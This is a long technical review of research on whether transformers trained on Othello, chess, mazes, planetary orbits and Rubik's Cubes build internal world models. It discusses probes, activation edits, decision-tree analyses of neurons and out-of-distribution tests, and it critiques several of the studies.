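Li and colleagues compared the two models using latent saliency maps, which show how much each disc contributes to a move. They take the probability p₀ that the model gives to a move, flip the disc on square s in the activations, and record the new probability p_s. The saliency of the square is

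S_s = p₀ − p_s

In the position above, c4 is legal because the white disc on d4 lies between c4 and the black disc on e4. Flipping either disc would make the move illegal, so d4 and e4 should have high saliency for c4, and d6 should have little. The synthetic model's maps have high values almost only on the discs that make the move legal. The championship model's maps usually have high values on those discs too, but also on many others.

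Li and colleagues attribute the difference to strategy, because an expert's choice of move depends on the whole board, not just on which moves are legal. This is plausible, but the edits rely on the probe, and a less accurate probe may change more than the intended disc, so some of the spread could come from imprecise edits. The maps can also miss discs that matter. If a move flips discs along two lines, changing a disc in one line leaves the move legal because of the other, so the map may not highlight either line.

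*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger difference between the two models using only their outputs. The first test uses two openings that lead to the same board. The same continuations are legal after both, so a model that tracks the board should accept the same ones. A model counts as accepting a move if it gives that move a probability above 1%. The second test uses two different boards and measures how many of the continuations that are legal on only one board are accepted by the model on that board alone. The third, the detour test, lets the model play a game but sometimes replaces its chosen move with another legal one.

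| Test | Championship model | Synthetic model |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same continuations | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Different boards told apart (recall) | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Fully legal games, no moves replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Fully legal games, 1% of moves replaced at random | 66% | 99% |
| Fully legal games, 10% replaced | 5% | 97% |
| Fully legal games, 50% replaced | 1% | 99% |

The first score is harsher than it looks because the model fails on a pair of openings if even one of 30 sampled continuations contains a move that it accepts after one opening but not the other. A model that puts most of its probability on a few moves gives many other legal moves a probability near 1%. The detour test avoids this problem because it checks only whether the model's chosen moves are legal.

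The championship model usually goes on to make an illegal move if even a few of its chosen moves are replaced. When each move has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 55% of 60-move games would contain no replacement. If all of those stay legal, only about a quarter of the remaining games can have stayed legal to the end. Using the model's lowest-ranked legal move as the replacement gave similar results, with 70% of games staying legal at the 1% rate and 1% at the 10% rate.

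These tests do not show whether the model loses track of the board after an unusual move or still represents the board correctly and chooses an illegal move anyway. Reading its internal board with a probe after each such move would distinguish the two. If that board were wrong, one could correct it with an edit and see whether the model returned to legal play.

### What the training games have to do with it

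The two models were trained on games that differ in number, variety and the players' aims. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) suggests that the human-game model did poorly because its dataset was small, which appears to be right for the error rate on familiar games. When Yuan and Søgaard trained their seven models from scratch on 200,000 synthetic games, the top move was illegal 13.6% to 21.2% of the time. With the smaller set of championship games, the range was 3.6% to 5.7%, so expert play led to fewer errors for the same number of games.

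However, each model was tested on the kind of game it had trained on, and expert games are easier to predict. Strong players repeat openings and avoid most legal moves, so a model can learn to continue their games without learning which moves are legal in other positions. This would explain how the championship model can play legally when it chooses every move itself but fail after one move is replaced with an unusual one.

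The same detours are not unusual for the synthetic model, because it trained on random legal moves and a game with random legal replacements looks much like its training data. Its near-perfect scores show that it learned the rules for ordinary legal play, but they are weak evidence of how it handles other inputs. The edits to unreachable boards test it outside that range, because no sequence of legal moves could have produced those boards.

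A model can learn the rules even when the players in its training games have strong preferences. Baldwin generated 5 million games in which each player favored one corner of the board, choosing the legal move closest to it 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A model trained on these games made legal moves 99.8% of the time in games with this bias and 98.6% in games without it. Probes could read its internal board accurately, and edits to single discs still worked.

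Baldwin then tried to edit the preference itself. Pushing the activations from "top left" toward "top right" could change the model's first choice, but its original choice still scored above other legal moves. Attempts to fully reverse the preference failed, and stronger pushes made the model score all moves about equally, legal or not. The pushes also changed the board state decoded by the probe, so the preference and the board state were not fully separate in the activations.

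The corner-seeking players' games may have helped the model because there were far more of them than expert games, and because a fifth of the moves were random, which regularly led to positions that a player with a fixed aim would avoid. Training a model on 140,000 synthetic games and testing it on the same detours would help separate these two effects. If it recovered from replaced moves better than the championship model despite making more errors in ordinary games, the variety of the training games would matter more than their number.

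## One general rule or many local ones

The edits to Othello-GPT's internal board show that the network uses the board, but not how it computes legal moves from it. It might apply one procedure to every square, or it might have learned hundreds of separate conditions, each for one square and one arrangement of discs. On unfamiliar boards, a general procedure would handle rare arrangements as well as common ones, but a list of conditions would fail on any arrangement the network hadn't learned in training.

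### Two ways to obey the flanking rule

A general procedure applies the same check to every empty square. It moves outward in each of the eight directions and looks for a row of opposing discs that ends in one of the player's own.

The alternative is a list of conditions. For a move on c4 that flanks discs in the direction of h4, the list needs four:

- d4 is yours (the opponent's) and e4 is mine
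- d4 and e4 are yours and f4 is mine
- d4, e4 and f4 are yours and g4 is mine
- d4, e4, f4 and g4 are yours and h4 is mine

The whole board has 1,036 such patterns, but 960 are enough for the game because the other 76 belong to the four center squares, where nobody ever plays.

A complete list of local rules gives the same answer as the general procedure on every possible board, so editing the internal board could not distinguish them. Even an incomplete list would usually pass such a test. If a network lacked the last condition for c4, an edit would reveal the omission only if the resulting board had four opposing discs between c4 and the player's own disc on h4, and no other line made c4 legal.

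To tell whether a model uses one general rule or many local ones, researchers have to examine the network's components. Disabling part of a general procedure should disturb moves all over the board, while disabling one local condition should affect one square, and only when that condition makes the move legal.

### Neurons that respond to single patterns

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for such components in the model trained on synthetic games and published an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, on the forum LessWrong. They number the model's eight layers from 0 to 7.

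Some of the neurons they found help compute the state of the board. One neuron in layer 1 becomes active when a player has just moved to a4 and both b4 and c4 are occupied. It pushes the internal board toward "yours" on b4, c4 and d4. This is often right, because a new disc on a4 tends to flip the discs beside it, which then belong to the opponent of the player about to move. But the neuron activates regardless of the colors of the discs on b4 and c4. If either is "mine", the neuron pushes the board the wrong way, and the network reaches the correct colors only in later layers. The neuron also does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

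Other neurons respond to patterns that make a move legal. Lin and colleagues scored each neuron by F1, which is high only if the neuron is active in nearly all positions with its patterns and in almost no others. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99, each for patterns that make one particular move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns. With a threshold of 0.9 and no restriction to a single move, coverage was 90.6%.

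Ablating these neurons had a local effect, as we would expect if the model used a list of conditions. In layers 3 to 6, the ablations lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other squares by only 0.03%. In the last layer they raised the probability of the move by 15%, so the neurons there normally lower the probability of legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that this evens out the probabilities, since the players in the training games chose among legal moves at random. The small effect in the earlier layers suggests that several neurons contribute to each move, or that later layers compensate for the loss of one.

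Lin and colleagues conclude that the network probably uses a "bag" of independent heuristics, though they cannot rule out that it has also learned a compact algorithm. One commenter on the post objected that the two can look identical. A short program for checking moves performs a long series of local checks. If a network performs all of those checks at once, an observer sees only many small conditions, even though a few lines of code would generate them all.

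A transformer's design also limits its ability to replay a game move by move, so the absence of such a replay is not a sign of shallow learning. A replay can take up to 60 steps, and the network has eight layers. A second commenter pointed out that a layer cannot use the finished boards from earlier moves to compute the current one, because they all become available at the same depth.

The commenters' points weaken the argument from the number of pattern neurons. The neuron for a4 is better evidence of heuristics because it relies on a shortcut that is sometimes wrong, but an efficient parallel circuit can also contain false branches that later steps suppress. The network's mistakes, which Lin and colleagues propose to study, would provide a more informative test. Illegal moves should cluster around patterns that were rare in training if the network learned each condition separately, and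 much less so if the conditions have a common source.

### Finding the rules automatically

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used decision trees instead of searching by hand. A decision tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. They trained one tree per MLP neuron on 6,000 games to predict the neuron's activation from the color or emptiness of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. They limited each tree to four questions in a row. A path that ends in a high activation gives a readable condition, such as "this square is empty, the next one is yours and the one after that is mine".

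They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree accounts for. In layer 5, 913 of 2,048 neurons (about 45%) had an R² above 0.7. The limit of four questions probably excludes some neurons that follow rules, because a pattern with one flanked disc takes three questions and a pattern with three flanked discs takes five.

To test whether the trees capture what the neurons do, Singh and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its tree's output while the network ran. The network's moves remained almost as accurate. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average activations, accuracy fell sharply, especially for neurons in layers 5 and 6.

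A finer ablation tested individual patterns. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board.

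| Effect on the legal move | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% | 0.76% |

Singh and colleagues describe the effect as five to ten times stronger for the matching pattern. That holds at the strictest thresholds, but the average drop was only twice as large. For all 60 squares, the last row was 5.8% against 1.5%, because the neurons for squares near the center seem to overlap more in function. The neurons are partly specific to a pattern, but they are rarely the only reason the network rates a move as legal, since in most positions the move still scored above every illegal one after the ablation.

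The network's many local conditions for identifying legal moves seem to draw on a shared representation of the board. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes that read the squares with 99.4% accuracy after layer 5, then removed the probes' directions from the activations and trained new ones. The new probes were right 33% of the time, which is chance for three options, so there was no second linear copy of the board. They also cite 2025 work by Jim Maar that found circuits carrying changes of ownership from move to move across the whole board. No list of single-pattern rules describes this process.

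### Testing what a network learns next

Another way to look for a general world model is to teach a network something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) do this with an inductive bias probe, which tests how a learner tends to extrapolate from a few examples. They argue that if a network has learned the Othello board, a little training on a question about the board should lead it to give the same answer for any two lists of moves that produce the same board.

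They give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the weights. They then record the copy's predictions on other lists of moves and repeat the procedure with 100 sets of labels. The two measures are

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB measures whether the network makes the same predictions for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether its predictions distinguish one state from another. Both are necessary because a network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

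Suppose the lists a₁ and a₂ lead to board A, b leads to board B, and c leads to board C. Boards A and B have the same legal moves, while C has different ones. After four rounds of fine-tuning, a network makes these predictions:

| Round | a₁ | a₂ | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictions for a₁ and a₂ always match, so R-IB is 1. Five pairs of lists lead to different boards, which gives 20 comparisons over the four rounds. The predictions match in 14 of them, so D-IB is 1 − 14/20 = 0.3. A network that kept the three boards apart would score about 0.5, because two randomly labelled boards share a label half the time. The shortfall comes entirely from A and B, which this network never distinguishes because it groups boards by their legal moves.

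### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They trained a transformer and four recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from one move to the next, on 20 million Othello games. The transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, but the model scored only 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer with random initial weights scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so learning to play had not helped by these measures.

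To find out what the networks used instead, Vafa and colleagues split D-IB into pairs of boards that have the same legal moves and pairs that don't.

| Network | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| RNN | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All five networks were worse at telling boards apart when the boards had the same legal moves. They only tended to group these boards together, since complete grouping would give zero in the first column. In a related test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the board itself. The boards often contained errors but frequently had the same legal moves as the true board. Such errors don't affect which moves are legal next, but they can matter later, when the discs that the network got wrong begin to affect what is legal.

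*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this tendency to the part of the training signal that comes directly from predicting the next move, which favors squares that affect which moves are legal now. The network also keeps information about the other squares, partly because computing a square early can help later predictions and partly because the weights that track a square when it matters also operate when it does not. This would explain how a probe can read nearly every square even in a network that tends to group boards by their legal moves.

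### What fine-tuning can miss

A low score on the inductive bias probe could mean that the network has no good internal board, or that fine-tuning did not use the one it has. The same study contains evidence for the second explanation. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello transformer to predict which color had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had never learned to play. What it had learned from the games clearly helped it answer a new question about the board. Across the networks, better inductive bias scores did correlate with better results on such questions (0.46 to 0.97), but five designs are too few to establish much.

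*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows directly that fine-tuning can bypass a good internal map. Park trained a small transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The network received code numbers for the cities instead of their coordinates, but it developed an internal map that linear probes could read accurately.

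Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on questions that included them. After fine-tuning on angle questions, the network could use the new cities in all seven kinds of question, but after fine-tuning on distance questions, it could use them only for distances. Mixing distance questions with another kind often gave worse results than leaving them out, and the errors in the new cities' decoded coordinates were almost ten times as large. When Park included the invented cities from the start of training, the network placed them as accurately as any others, so their location in the ocean was not the problem. Park concludes that a network can use one shared map to answer questions while fine-tuning stores new facts elsewhere. The mechanism is unknown, and adding new cities differs from attaching new labels to familiar boards, but the result undermines the inference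 that a network lacks a world model because it performs poorly after fine-tuning.

The Othello scores also depend on the details of the test. With 10 labelled examples instead of 100, the transformer scored 0.86 for respecting the board and 0.36 for distinguishing boards. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. All the test inputs came from 210 openings of ten moves that used the same squares in different orders. Vafa and colleagues chose these openings so that a network could not succeed just by checking whether two lists contained the same moves, but the boards are unusually similar and come only from the start of the game.

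Vafa and colleagues also trained their own, larger transformer, with 12 layers, instead of using the eight-layer 2022 model that earlier researchers edited. Nobody has shown that either network both passes the board edits and fails the inductive bias probe. One could fine-tune the 2022 model on random labels for boards, then flip a disc on its internal board and see whether the predicted label changes to match the edited board. If the label did not change to match but the predicted moves still changed correctly, the network would be using its internal board to predict moves but not labels.

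### Planets without a law of gravity

In the same study's orbit experiment, which has attracted more attention, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its R² was above 0.9999. That figure alone is not very impressive because planets move little between observations, but the network's error one step ahead was also about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet does not move.

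They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so the network could not work out the size of the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on the forces in 9,000 systems and on two force values from each of 1,000 test systems. Anyone who knew how force depends on distance could calculate the remaining values.

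The network's predictions did not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the predictions. The search produced five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them did not involve distance. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). As a check, they applied the same search to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law every time. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, also failed. Three language models from 2025 mostly did poorly when a prompt gave them ten force values per system, though the prompt did not label the values as forces.

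Vafa and colleagues' inference that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample goes beyond what the experiment supports. Each of the five samples was 1,000 random points from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If a single consistent law had governed those predictions, the search should have found roughly the same formula each time. Five unrelated formulas suggest that none of them describes the predictions well. The network failed to apply Newton's law, but this result does not show that it applied five other laws.

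*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token, so the network had to learn from the data which intervals are neighbors. In the published model, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token had an R² of only 0.86. With positions this imprecise, the network can hardly calculate the distances on which gravity depends.

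Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use, and probed it for the force and for the shape of the orbit. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses in the 17th century, decades before Newton explained them by a force.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
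|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the path and continues along it. It also predicted the orbits more accurately than the version with two positions, so nothing in the original task favored Newton's law. Fitting an ellipse is also a general rule, and it works for every planet in the training data, but it doesn't give the quantity Vafa and colleagues asked for. A network that fails on one proposed world model may therefore have learned a different general rule, so the failure isn't evidence that it relies on many local ones.

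The evidence for either rule comes only from probes. A network given two positions can hardly avoid representing something close to the force, because the force is roughly proportional to the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one. Editing the network's representation would be a more convincing test of the ellipses. If Liu and colleagues are right, changing the represented length of the ellipse partway through an orbit should make the predicted planet follow the new ellipse.

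## Chess, mazes and puzzle cubes: removing pieces and opening paths

Othello has only one kind of piece, and the models whose internal boards were successfully edited had been trained on computer-generated games. Chess is harder to track because its six kinds of piece move differently, pieces block one another, and no move may leave the player's own king under attack. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen tested whether a network trained on games between people also builds an internal board and uses it to choose moves.

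Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello collection. The models read each game one character at a time, in ordinary chess notation, and were trained only to predict the next character. The 8-layer model made legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer model 99.8%. In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the models were not reproducing memorized games.

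### Deleting a piece from the internal board

For each square, a linear probe chose among 13 possibilities: empty, or one of either player's six kinds of piece. The best probe on the 16-layer model was right for 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a probe on a network with random weights.

To test whether the model uses this board, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and deleted it from the activations. Suppose the model is about to move its pawn from c2 to c3. The edit subtracts the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers, while the list of moves played stays the same. The model should then stop moving the pawn and treat c2 as empty. For example, its queen on d3 could now move to c2, which the pawn had been blocking.

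The experiment sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions. The table gives the share of the 16-layer model's moves that were legal, first on the real board and then on the board without the deleted piece.

| | Real board | Board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Piece deleted from the activations | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Without an edit, 40.5% of the model's moves are legal. Most of the illegal moves occur because the model moves the removed piece, which it would have moved if it were still on the board. With the edit, 92.0% of moves are legal.

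That rise alone would be weak evidence of an edited board. An edit that only discouraged moves from c2 would also produce it, because most of the model's other moves are legal with or without the pawn. But such an edit would leave nearly all moves legal on the real board, and the share that were legal there fell to 85.4%. On the edited board, 92.0% were legal, so at least 6.6% of all moves were legal only because the piece was gone, like the queen's move to c2. A disturbance unrelated to the board would rarely produce such moves.

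The edit worked less well than the best edits in Othello. In the probe's picture of the board after one deletion, the c2 pawn had disappeared but the other pawns had become less distinct, so some of the remaining illegal moves may come from damage to the model's representation of neighboring pieces. The result also depended on the edit's strength. When Karvonen searched many strengths for each position to find one that gave legal moves, about 98% of moves were legal. This is an upper limit, because the strength was chosen using the legality of the moves.

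Deleting a piece that shields its king would be a harder test. The deletion puts the king in check, so nearly every other move should become illegal, including moves by pieces far from the edited square. The published figures are averages over all positions, with no separate results for these cases.

Editing one layer at a time shows where the 8-layer model uses its internal board. Without any edit, 41.0% of its moves were legal on the board with the piece removed. Editing several layers raised this to 90.4%.

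| Edited layer | Legal without the piece |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Edits to the first two layers made the model perform worse than no edit did, so they probably damaged its processing. An edit to the fifth layer worked almost as well as the edit to several layers. An edit to the last layer had almost no effect, as in Othello-GPT.

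This pattern helps to explain an apparently contrary result in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and concluded that the board a probe reads has no causal role in most of them. They calculated which small changes to the activations would most affect the probe's board and which would most affect the next move, and found the two directions nearly perpendicular. But their probes read only the last layer, and by then a model has probably finished using its board, so the board could still guide the choice of move several layers earlier.

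### Making the model play better

The models never received players' Elo ratings, which rise as players beat stronger opponents, as input. Even so, a linear probe on the 16-layer model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a random network. Estimating players' strength helps predict their moves, since strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position.

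Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players, and added the resulting skill vector to the model's activations throughout a game. The model played against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, rated around 1300. The table shows the 16-layer model's win rate over 5,000 games, counting a draw as half a win.

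| Start of the game | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

Making the model play worse proves little, since many disturbances would do that. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is much better evidence, because a random disturbance is unlikely to improve the model's play.

The skill vector changes the model's preferences among legal moves and leaves the rules mostly intact. Karvonen chose strengths that kept more than 98% of moves legal, and a much stronger intervention made the model produce illegal moves and random characters. Skill and legality are therefore separable only within a certain range of strengths. Even so, the result is cleaner than Baldwin's attempt to change an Othello model's preferred corner, which also altered its internal board.

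The experiment also gives a reason to be careful when judging a model's ability by its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. The unedited model plays badly after 20 random moves, and Karvonen's explanation is that it is partly imitating weak players. Its task is to predict what the players would do, and a game that opens with random moves looks like a game between weak players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. If this explanation is right, the bad play was not simply an inability to handle strange positions, and the vector restored an ability the model already had.

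### Legal play after strange openings

When a game becomes unusual, a model can make weaker moves and more illegal ones. Balogh and Jelasity tested legality with a program that plays White and makes only legal moves. It picks the move after which the model assigns the highest probability to some illegal reply. One of their models learned to predict moves from the same Lichess collection that Karvonen used, with the longest games removed.

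| White's strategy | Opening from the training games | 60 random opening moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 11% | 50% |
| Moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply | 38–39% | 86% |

The figures give the share of games in which the model eventually made an illegal move. They look far worse than a legal-move rate above 99%, partly because a single illegal move is enough for a game to be counted. If the model had a 1% chance of making an illegal move at each reply, about 45% of 60-reply games would contain one. Comparing the columns avoids this problem and shows that random openings made the model much less reliable, although White's moves were legal throughout.

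A wrong internal board doesn't seem to be the usual cause of illegal moves. In another attack, White chose moves that made the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. This rarely led the Lichess model to make an illegal move, and about four-fifths of its illegal moves were also illegal on the probe's board. The model may go wrong when it uses the board to choose a move, though a last-layer probe may not read the same version of the board that the middle layers used.

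### Positions that training left out

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter model to choose the move that Stockfish rates best. The input is a line of text that records where every piece stands and whose turn it is, so the model does not have to work out the board from a list of moves.

They removed about 2.5 million of the roughly 528 million training positions. In each removed position, a player had more pieces of some kind than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color. Both can arise in real games when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. They then tested the model on positions like these and on several others missing from the training data.

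| Test positions | Legal moves | Engine's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

On chess puzzles with extra pieces or same-colored bishops, 99.6% of the model's moves were legal. In each of the four illegal moves, the model moved a pinned piece, which had to stay in place to protect its king. It moved legally in the other 338 puzzle positions with a pinned piece.

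The last row of the table comes from artificial boards with 3 to 15 white knights, 2 to 4 white rooks and a king on each side. About one in ten of the model's moves on these boards was illegal. Black has only a king, which can't pin anything, so these moves must have broken a simpler rule than the one about pins, for instance by landing on one of White's own pieces or moving the white king next to the black one.

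Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the model extends the rules to unfamiliar boards better than it adapts its strategy. The model's moves matched the engine's about as often as random legal moves would, which seems to support this. The model chose the engine's top move 2.0% of the time and one of its top ten 13.8% of the time. A knight has 5.25 moves on average on an empty board. With nine knights and three rooks, and allowing for blocked squares, White would have roughly 65 to 70 legal moves. A random choice would match the engine's top move about 1.5% of the time and fall among its top ten about 15% of the time.

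But agreement with the engine is a poor measure of strategy on these boards. With a dozen knights against a lone king, many moves may win equally fast, so the engine's top move is partly arbitrary. It would be better to count how often the model's move preserves the quickest win.

Whole games give clearer evidence of the gap between following the rules and playing well. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The model made legal moves 96% of the time, but it finished last in a tournament against five weakened versions of a chess engine. In standard chess, it came third of six against similar opponents.

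These results do not directly validate the piece deletions in Karvonen's models. In the notation of *MetaOthello*, the 270-million-parameter model needs only the validation rule V, which gives the legal moves, while Karvonen's models also need some equivalent of the update rule U. The larger model was also trained on an engine's choices instead of human games, and nobody edited its activations. Its success shows that a transformer can apply much of V to unfamiliar boards when they are written out in full, but an edited internal board may be imprecise or conflict with the recorded moves.

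The larger model would still be useful for checking the method. A researcher could remove the c2 pawn from the input text in one run and from the activations in another, then compare the moves. The first run would show which moves the activation edit should produce. This check is not possible with a model that takes only legal games as input.

### Opening a path in a maze

Mazes allow a similar comparison because a connection between two squares can be specified in the input or through an edit. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mazes written as text. The input lists the connections between neighboring squares in random order, with a semicolon after each, and then names the start and the target. The network must write the shortest path between them. The training mazes contained no loops, so each had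 exactly one solution.

Spies and colleagues studied two models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, attention in the first layer collects the two squares of a connection and writes them into the residual stream at the semicolon. To find a feature for each connection, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large set. Terry represents each connection with a single feature, while Stan uses two, one specific to the connection and a general one that appears for all of them. The researchers think this two-part code explains why earlier attempts to edit such models with probe directions failed.

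To open a connection, they set its feature at the semicolons to the highest value they had observed for it. To close one, they set the feature to zero. They tested 200 mazes for each connection.

Suppose four squares form a block, with a and b on top and d and c below, and the maze connects a to b, b to c and c to d. The only path from a to d is a, b, c, d. If the edit opens a connection between a and d, the model should go straight from a to d. To test closing a connection, the experimenters start from an input that includes the one between a and d and switch off its feature. The model should then take the longer path.

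Opening connections worked more often than closing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it doesn't. Another possible reason is that the two squares' tokens remain in the input after an edit closes the connection between them, so later layers can read the connection again. Later layers can't undo an opened connection this way, because no input tokens mark missing connections. Blocking later layers from attending to the two squares' tokens would test this explanation. If closing then worked as well as opening, the asymmetry would come from this self-repair and not from how the model represents a maze.

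The inputs also differed. An opening edit starts from an ordinary maze, while a closing edit starts from a maze with an extra connection, and that maze may contain a loop that never appeared in training.

All of Stan's closing edits failed, but only because Stan could not handle the longer inputs. It learned a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and each connection adds four tokens, so the extra connection pushed later tokens into positions that training had not covered. We therefore can't tell from these failures whether Stan can close a connection.

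The edits that opened paths avoided the length limit because they added a connection without adding tokens. They worked in 35% of cases, even though Stan fails when the same connections appear in the text. So the part of the model that finds paths can sometimes handle mazes that the model fails on when they are given as text. The Othello edits similarly produced boards that no legal list of moves could reach, but they succeeded far more often. Stan's rate may be lower because of its two-part code, since the experimenters had to switch on the connection's feature at semicolons that belonged to other connections.

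The strength of the edit mattered here too. Setting every feature to the same fixed value was usually less effective than setting each feature to its own maximum.

### When removing a feature does nothing

Attempts to remove information failed more thoroughly in a different kind of maze solver. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studies a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudokus and 30-by-30 mazes by revising its answer over 16 rounds. The network carries two sets of activations between rounds, a slow state that changes once per cycle and a fast state that changes several times.

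By the last round, linear probes predicted with about 90% accuracy whether the current answer broke a Sudoku rule, or whether a path connected the start to the target. But removing the probes' directions affected the answers no more than removing random directions. Features from a sparse autoencoder had larger effects, but deleting the 50 most important ones did no more damage than deleting 50 others chosen at random.

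Edits to a whole state had much larger effects. Setting the slow state to zero in every round reduced the share of valid maze paths by 32.5 percentage points. Replacing the fast state with another maze's, from round 4 onward, reduced it by 43 to 56 points. In Sudoku, copying the slow state from another puzzle moved the answer toward that puzzle and even changed some of the starting digits, which a solver must not change.

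The network evidently uses information in these states, but removing a few directions does not eliminate it. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the necessary information is spread across the activations. The network's design may also help it recover, because every update of the fast state uses the original puzzle again. Rodrigues and Kang tested only removals of individual features, so it is unknown whether inserting one, such as an open square in a wall, would work better, as it did in Terry.

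### Replacing the whole state of a cube

Most of the networks discussed so far developed their internal states without being trained on them directly. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, tested whether explicit training on the state makes a network easier to edit. Their transformers solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's Cubes. Each network receives the colors of a scrambled cube and writes the moves that solve it. The input doesn't show how the colors change after each move, so the network has to track them itself.

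They compared three ways of training:

- The network learns only to predict the moves of a shortest solution.
- The network first learns to predict the color of every square after random moves, and then learns to solve cubes.
- The network learns both tasks at the same time.

The edit replaces the entire cube state S with another state T. For each square i, let vᵢ be the probe's direction for its color in S and uᵢ the direction for its color in T. Then

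h ← h − Σᵢ (vᵢ·h / ‖vᵢ‖²) vᵢ + Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ

The first sum removes the old colors and the second adds the new ones. The experimenters increase each strength αᵢ until the probe reads the new color by a clear margin, then rescale the vector to its original length. They repeat this in several later layers, but not in the last one.

Removing the colors one by one this way is exact only if their directions are perpendicular. If two squares share a direction v of length one, and v·h is 2.6, the formula subtracts 2.6 twice, leaving −2.6 instead of zero. Real directions overlap much less, but a cube with two squares along each edge has 24 squares, so small errors can add up.

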